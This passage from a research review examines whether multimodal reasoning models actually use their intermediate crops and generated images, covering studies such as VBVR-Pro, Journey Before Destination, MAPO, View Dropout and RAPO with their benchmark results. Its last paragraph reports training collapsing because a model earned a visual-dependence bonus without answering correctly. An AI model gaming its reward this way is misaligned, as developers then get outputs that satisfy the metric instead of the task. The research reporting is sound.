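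On V\*Bench, the average gap for DeepEyes rose by 0.412 with the requested crop and by 0.359 with a random one, so a random crop produced almost nine tenths of the rise. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of its rise depended on the crop's content. But Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when the gap already exceeded 0.95, which left almost no room for improvement. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, it depended on the requested crop but did not use it correctly. Its average VEG in those chains was −0.20, meaning the requested crop moved it further from the correct option than a random crop did.

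Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort the chains into three groups. "Calling without looking" covers chains in which the gap was above 0.95 before the first crop or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. "Looking without planning" covers chains with an informative crop in which the model kept cropping after the gap had passed 0.95 or used up its crops. The remaining chains count as calibrated.

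| Model | No crop | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 |

About 58% of the chains that called the tool without looking at the result had already committed to the final answer in the text before the crop, compared with 28% of the calibrated chains. The calibrated chains accounted for most of the gain from tools. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they added 7.6 points, and small losses in the other chains brought the total gain down to 6.9.

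The sorting rule partly produces that result. VEG is calculated from the correct option, so a chain can count as calibrated only if some crop moved the model towards the right answer, and such chains would be expected to show a gain. The contributions are also noisy, since Mini-o3 gained 1.9 points in chains where, by definition, no crop could have had much effect. The percentages in the table are more reliable than the split of the gain, and they support the narrower claim that most crops by three of the four models made little difference to the answer.

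Like the SCCM researchers, Wang and colleagues suspect the problem comes from training that rewards only the final answer, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model used its crop. Testing this hypothesis would take training runs that differ only in the reward.

### When the intermediate images carry the solution

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *VBVR-Pro*. They trained models on 1.25 million computer-generated problems from 250 kinds of task, such as finding a way through a maze or rotating a block. The models answer with pictures or video. A program locates the objects in the output and scores it from 0 to 1 on criteria such as whether a path crosses a wall. The test covers 100 kinds of task, half of which were not in the training data.

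Xu and colleagues ran the interventions on a version of SenseNova-U1, the strongest of the models that mix text and pictures. The model writes a step in words, generates a picture of the new state, and continues from both. The interventions changed what it received from its earlier steps.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own text and images | 0.638 |
| Text removed | 0.533 |
| Text contradicted, such as "right" for "left" | 0.530 |
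| Images removed | 0.099 |
| Images covered in strong noise | 0.190 |

Removing the images lowered the score about five times as much as removing the text. Training experiments also suggest that the images matter more, though less strongly. A version trained on one picture per solution instead of several scored 0.527, and a version trained with the text replaced by meaningless placeholders scored 0.629. The same changes had little effect on a second model, ThinkMorph, which scored 0.349 and 0.374, compared with 0.373 for the full version.

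Differences between the tasks explain much of the reversal. In a maze, the third picture shows where the piece is after the second move, which the original image cannot show and a short sentence may not record exactly. In V\*Bench, the answer is already in the original photograph, and a crop only enlarges it. DeepEyes can therefore answer correctly without using the crop, but SenseNova-U1 needs the current state to draw the next one.

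The form of the answer also matters. SenseNova-U1 must output a picture, so an error in an earlier picture can carry into the output that the program scores, whereas the models in the crop studies had to output a word or a letter. SenseNova-U1 was also trained on complete solutions in which every intermediate picture was correct, while DeepEyes's training gave no feedback on whether a crop was good.

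Part of the gap in the table may arise because the image changes were more severe than the text changes. A missing or noisy picture is unlike anything in the training data and could disrupt the model whatever the picture was meant to show, whereas changing "left" to "right" leaves a normal sentence. A clean picture of a wrong state, such as one with the piece one square off, would be a fairer comparison and would also test whether the model follows the picture's content. The experiments establish that the model depends on having a usable picture, but the training comparison is better evidence that the pictures help.

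Results for a single model on different tasks support the task-based explanation. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) tests the original ThinkMorph on tasks with text answers. On VSP, the planning test, removing the generated image or replacing it with a blank canvas, noise or a copy of the input lowered accuracy by 45 to 52 points. A copy of the input did as badly as noise, so the model needed the new content in its drawing.

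On jigsaw puzzles and MMVP, leaving the image out changed accuracy by at most 2.0 points and cut the response time by about half. The answers matched those of the full method on 95 to 97% of questions, as often as two ordinary runs matched each other. On 41% of the questions in BLINK's jigsaw task and 28% of those in MMVP, ThinkMorph had stated its answer in words before drawing, and it kept that answer 98% of the time. Replacing the image with noise still lowered its MMVP score by 8.3 points, so a bad image could reduce accuracy even where the model's own drawing did not help. On V\*Bench, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 64.9% without the model's drawings.

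## Finding and repairing wrong or ignored steps

A wrong step leads to further errors because every later step builds on it. *Walk the Talk* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to identify the colour of a small helmet in a large photograph. The model writes that it needs to zoom in on the motorcycle, which is a sensible plan, but the crop box it gives covers an unrelated part of the scene. It then continues as if the crop showed the motorcycle and wrongly answers "white".

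In an example from *Reliable Thinking with Images*, the model mistook a stone pillar for a trash can, noticed the mistake from the crop, and still gave a wrong answer, which fits Jin and colleagues' finding that models are poor at abstaining. In another example, the model cropped a tram and a black car correctly but misjudged their positions because it ignored perspective. A badly drawn line misleads later steps just as a bad crop does. In See2Think, the models planned drawings far better than the renderer carried them out.

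### Checking each sentence against the image

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measured how often the steps themselves are false. They studied text-only chains, so their steps are sentences, not crops. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image. It then splits the chain into steps, labels each as perception (a statement about the picture) or reasoning, and marks every perception step as grounded or ungrounded. The score is

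unfaithful perception rate = ungrounded perception steps / all perception steps

To test the judge, two of the researchers labelled 300 chains by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge reached 0.93 with them on the number of perception steps and 0.69 on the number of ungrounded ones. On science questions, agreement on the number of ungrounded steps was only 0.56, below the 0.6 that the paper treats as acceptable. The scores compare counts for each chain, so the judge could flag the wrong sentence and still agree with a person who flagged the right one.

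Before correction, between 7% and 22% of perception steps were ungrounded, depending on the model and benchmark. This rate predicts accuracy poorly. Of four models tested on MMVP, the one with the most ungrounded steps (11.8%) had the highest accuracy, and the one with the fewest (6.9%) had the lowest.

The paper's averages allow a rough estimate of how often a right answer comes with an ungrounded step. Chains had about 3.3 perception steps each, and 13.4% of these steps were ungrounded on the MMEvalPro benchmark. If errors were independent, 38% of chains (1 − 0.866^3.3) would contain at least one. Only 21% of the answers were wrong, so at least 17% of all chains would have reached the right answer despite a false statement about the picture. However, errors cluster (one chain had eight), so the true minimum is lower. An answer also does not necessarily depend on every step before it.

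### Rewriting the false sentence

Uppaal and colleagues' correction method needs no training. A detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first step that isn't grounded in the image. The reasoning model gets up to three attempts to rewrite that step, with an instruction to base it on the image. It then continues the chain from the corrected text, and the detector checks the rest.

| Model and benchmark | Ungrounded steps, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
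|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2 | 1.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

Grounding improved in every row. The accuracy gains on MMEvalPro and HallusionBench exceed three standard errors, but the MMVP results are hard to interpret. MMVP has 300 questions with two options each, so guessing would score about 50% if each question counts separately. Three of the four models started well below that, so there was likely a problem extracting their answers.

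The drop in ungrounded steps also depends partly on the choice of detector. Claude 3.7, used as the detector, reproduced the labels of the judge, Claude 4, almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 97.8 for ungrounded steps. (F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are truly ungrounded with the share of ungrounded steps that the detector flags.) The method therefore removes nearly every step the judge would flag, including those it would flag by mistake. When ThinkLite-VL acted as its own detector, ungrounded steps on MMVP fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, they fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%, so better grounding did not always improve accuracy.

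Of 5,532 flagged steps, the models fixed 38% on the first rewrite and 60% within three. Uppaal and colleagues think the other 40% stayed ungrounded because the model lacks the visual knowledge to describe those scenes correctly. The method mainly improves grounding. They tested it on four models, all derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and on three benchmarks that depend heavily on perception, and left planning and dialogue to later work.

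### Can models grade visual steps?

A strong judge is expensive, and it has to handle crops as well as sentences. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *What, Whether and How?*, tested multimodal models as process reward models, which score each step of a chain instead of only its answer. Their benchmark, ThinkWithImages-PRMBench, contains 1,206 chains by DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and two sizes of a third model, ViGoRL. Five people labelled the 12,714 steps. They found 41.2% of them incorrect, and sorted the errors into seven types:

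- missing an object
- misreading an attribute, such as a colour
- misreading a relation between objects
- misunderstanding the question
- giving a correct answer that does not follow from the reasoning
- using a tool wrongly
- continuing after a step has already settled the answer

The models graded the steps much worse than people did. People reached 81.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 80.1, while the best F1 score among the models was 45.7, from Ovis2-34B. Calling every step correct would give 52.8% accuracy, and none of the 12 models beat that. LLaVA-OneVision-7B came closest, at 52.4%, but its F1 score of 2.6 shows that it hardly ever found an error. GPT-4o caught 4.6% of the tool errors, the type that includes the helmet crop, while people caught 82.3%.

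Zhou and colleagues also report a bias towards approval. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged 78.9% of correct samples and 38.8% of incorrect ones. Those rates cannot refer to the same steps as the main results, because across all the steps they would give an overall accuracy of at least 57%, and the main table lists 36.8% for that model. The bias may be real, but its size is uncertain.

Even poor graders can help choose among alternatives. In a separate experiment, the reasoning model proposed eight versions of each step and a grader picked one. Accuracy rose by 1 to 8% for most models, though Pixel Reasoner gained little or nothing.

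### Outvoting doubtful chains

*Reliable Thinking with Images* uses no grader. It samples up to 32 chains for each question and estimates the reliability of each from the model's own uncertainty, measured as the entropy −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible. For each chain, the method averages the entropy of the most uncertain tokens separately for the stage in which the model requests crops and the stage in which it answers. The negatives of these averages are the reliabilities w₁ and w₂.

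The method discards chains that fall into the lowest 40% at either stage. Each remaining chain then votes with the weight

C = exp( max(w₂ − w₁, 0) / (|w₁ + w₂| · τ) )

so a chain counts for more if the model became surer after seeing its crops. Suppose w₁ is −1.2 and w₂ is −0.4. The fraction is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, and with τ = 1, the setting for Qwen3-VL-Instruct, the chain gets about 1.6 votes. A chain that was equally unsure at both stages gets one. For Qwen3-VL-Thinking, τ is 0.1 and the first chain gets e⁵, or 148 votes, so a few chains can decide the result.

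The table compares this with a single chain and with a plain majority vote, for the 8-billion-parameter versions of both models.

| Benchmark | Thinking: one chain | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Instruct: one chain | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, attributes | 78.3 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| V\*Bench, positions | 73.7 | 77.6 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 89.5 | 90.8 |
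| TreeBench, perception | 63.1 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 64.4 | 68.4 | 70.5 |
| MathVision | 18.7 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 21.4 | 24.0 | 26.1 |
| LogicVista | 44.3 | 46.4 | 61.7 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 58.5 |

The weighted vote did best in every comparison. By stopping doubtful chains early, it also used about 60% fewer tokens on V\*Bench than completing all 32 chains. With DeepEyes, whose answers hardly depend on its crops, it beat the plain vote by one question on each part of V\*Bench.

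The method judges the crops by the words the model used to request them, without examining the crops themselves, so a chain that confidently crops the wrong place passes the filter. Grounding improves only slightly. On TreeBench, where annotators marked the relevant regions, the average overlap between the model's boxes and the true ones rose from 37.8% to 40.8% on reasoning questions and from 32.5% to 35.1% on perception questions. The largest gain in accuracy came on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning that does not depend on finding tiny objects, so much of the benefit probably comes from discarding uncertain reasoning of any kind. The method involves no training, and the gains extend from photographs to mathematics and logic.

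### Rewarding a crop that matches the plan

To prevent errors like the helmet crop, Yang and colleagues changed the training reward. Their method, multimodal agentic policy optimization (MAPO), requires the model to attach a specific label to every box, such as "the man in the red shirt" and not just "person". CLIP then measures how well the label fits the crop that comes back. For a chain with T crops, the score is

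R = (1/T) Σ λ^(T−t) · cos(label t, crop t)

With λ = 0.95, early crops count slightly less, which leaves the model some room to search. Two crops that score 0.20 and then 0.30 give (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.245. Training adds 0.4 times the normalized value of this score to the normalized answer reward.

Yang and colleagues trained Ovis2.5-9B with MAPO and with ordinary GRPO. MAPO scored 89.5% on V\*Bench and 79.8% on HR-Bench, against 88.6% and 77.8% for GRPO, and led by 0.3 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite. The V\*Bench lead amounts to fewer than two questions, and MAPO scored lower than GRPO on that benchmark's questions about positions (87.2% against 89.5%). The starting model scored 81.8% on V\*Bench and 71.1% on HR-Bench, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself.

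MAPO's advantage shows more clearly in the training curves. GRPO's reward collapsed late in training, when the model stopped calling its tools correctly, while MAPO's kept rising. The paper includes a proof that the extra signal makes training steadier, but the proof assumes that CLIP's score is a less noisy measure of good reasoning than answer correctness, which is most of what needs to be shown.

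Like IPVR's confirm step, CLIP's check is coarse, and a crop of the wrong motorcycle would match the label "motorcycle" about as well as a crop of the right one. The reward also does not measure whether the labelled object matters to the question. MAPO improves one kind of grounding, the agreement between a stated plan and the resulting crop. Yang and colleagues tested it only on three benchmarks of high-resolution photographs, the kind of image they trained the model to zoom in on, and did not test whether its answers depend on the crops. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) argues that the value of a tool call may be largely independent of the image it returns. If so, better crops alone would add little.

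### Hiding part of the original picture

*How and What to Imagine?* (Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite fault, in which the model ignores an intermediate image. The model sees two photographs of a room taken from different positions, generates a third image that combines them, such as a panorama, and then answers a question about the room. After the model was trained on examples in the ordinary way, removing the generated image barely changed its accuracy.

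Their remedy, View Dropout, acts only during training. It picks one of the two photographs at random and blocks the answer tokens from a rectangle that covers half of it. The tokens of the generated panorama still have access to everything, so information from the hidden half can reach the answer only through the panorama. The blocking starts after 500 training steps and becomes more frequent over the next 1,500, because using it from the beginning made learning collapse.

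The researchers trained Bagel on 7,921 questions about computer-generated rooms and tested it on five benchmarks outside that domain. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Trained to answer directly | Trained with panoramas | Panoramas and View Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSI | 27.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| MindCube | 41.1 | 36.9 | 34.1 |
| OmniSpatial | 37.1 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| STARE | 24.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
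| BLINK, several views | 45.1 | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| Average | 35.1 | 37.6 | 40.0 |

Adding View Dropout to training with panoramas raised scores by 2.4 points on average, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.018), but lowered them by 1.2 points on the computer-generated rooms. On 1,050 MindCube questions, it scored seven points lower than answering directly. With SenseNova-U1, View Dropout scored 2.5 points higher than panoramas alone, but only half a point higher than direct answers on the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

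View Dropout increased the model's dependence on the panorama it generates, as intended. Yang and colleagues let each model generate its panorama and then blocked the answer tokens from accessing it. This hardly changed accuracy after ordinary training, but on three of four benchmarks accuracy fell more for the model trained with View Dropout.

That does not make the panoramas accurate. When the researchers gave a separate model, Qwen3-VL-235B, a true panorama as a third image, its score on the computer-generated rooms rose by 10.8 points, but a panorama generated by the trained Bagel left its score unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that making the answer depend on a poor picture brings little benefit. They tested View Dropout beyond its training domain, but only on questions that combine several views or require a change of viewpoint.

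### Reflection anchors in long text chains

Long text-only chains have a related problem, the visual forgetting that Tian and colleagues described. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses it without inserting images. Its training method, RAPO, focuses on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, called reflection anchors. These are often words such as "examine", "reconsider" and "instead", where the chain could go in several directions.

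RAPO applies the usual GRPO update only at the anchors and adds a term that rewards dependence on the image:

bonus = γ · max(e^H − 2, 0) · √KL

H is the entropy at the anchor, and e^H is roughly the number of options still open. Two equally likely words give e^H = 2 and no bonus, while four give e^H = 4 and a bonus factor of 2. KL measures how much the predictions for the next one to three tokens change when the model cannot use the image or the earlier anchors. The earlier anchors are hidden too because they may already carry information from the image.

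On six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and general knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 49.6% before training, 53.4% after GRPO and 55.1% after RAPO. The 2B version averaged 37.2%, 40.8% and 43.0%. RAPO uses more compute per step, but 20 extra steps of GRPO brought the 2B model only to 41.5%. On Gemma3-4B, a model from another family, RAPO's gain over GRPO was only half a point.

RAPO tests transfer more broadly than MAPO and View Dropout do, because its six benchmarks are separate from the training data. The benchmarks are not entirely independent of the tuning, though, since the 2B model uses the bonus weight and window length that did best in the paper's ablations. Other window lengths still beat GRPO by one to two points.

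The training also made predictions depend more on the image. At the anchors, the average KL between predictions with and without the image rose from 0.30 to 0.55, although the bonus directly rewards a higher KL. Gong and colleagues found that the image's influence fades in most chains and falls closer to zero in those that end in a wrong answer. Attention to image tokens followed the same course in right and wrong chains, which weakens the evidence of forgetting that other researchers have drawn from attention measurements.

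Removing the visual bonus but keeping the anchors lowered the 2B model's average from 43.0% to 41.5%. The weight γ was 0.01 in the main runs. At 0.02, scores on the reasoning benchmarks were back near GRPO's level. At 0.1, training collapsed because the model could earn the bonus by reacting more strongly to the image without answering correctly.
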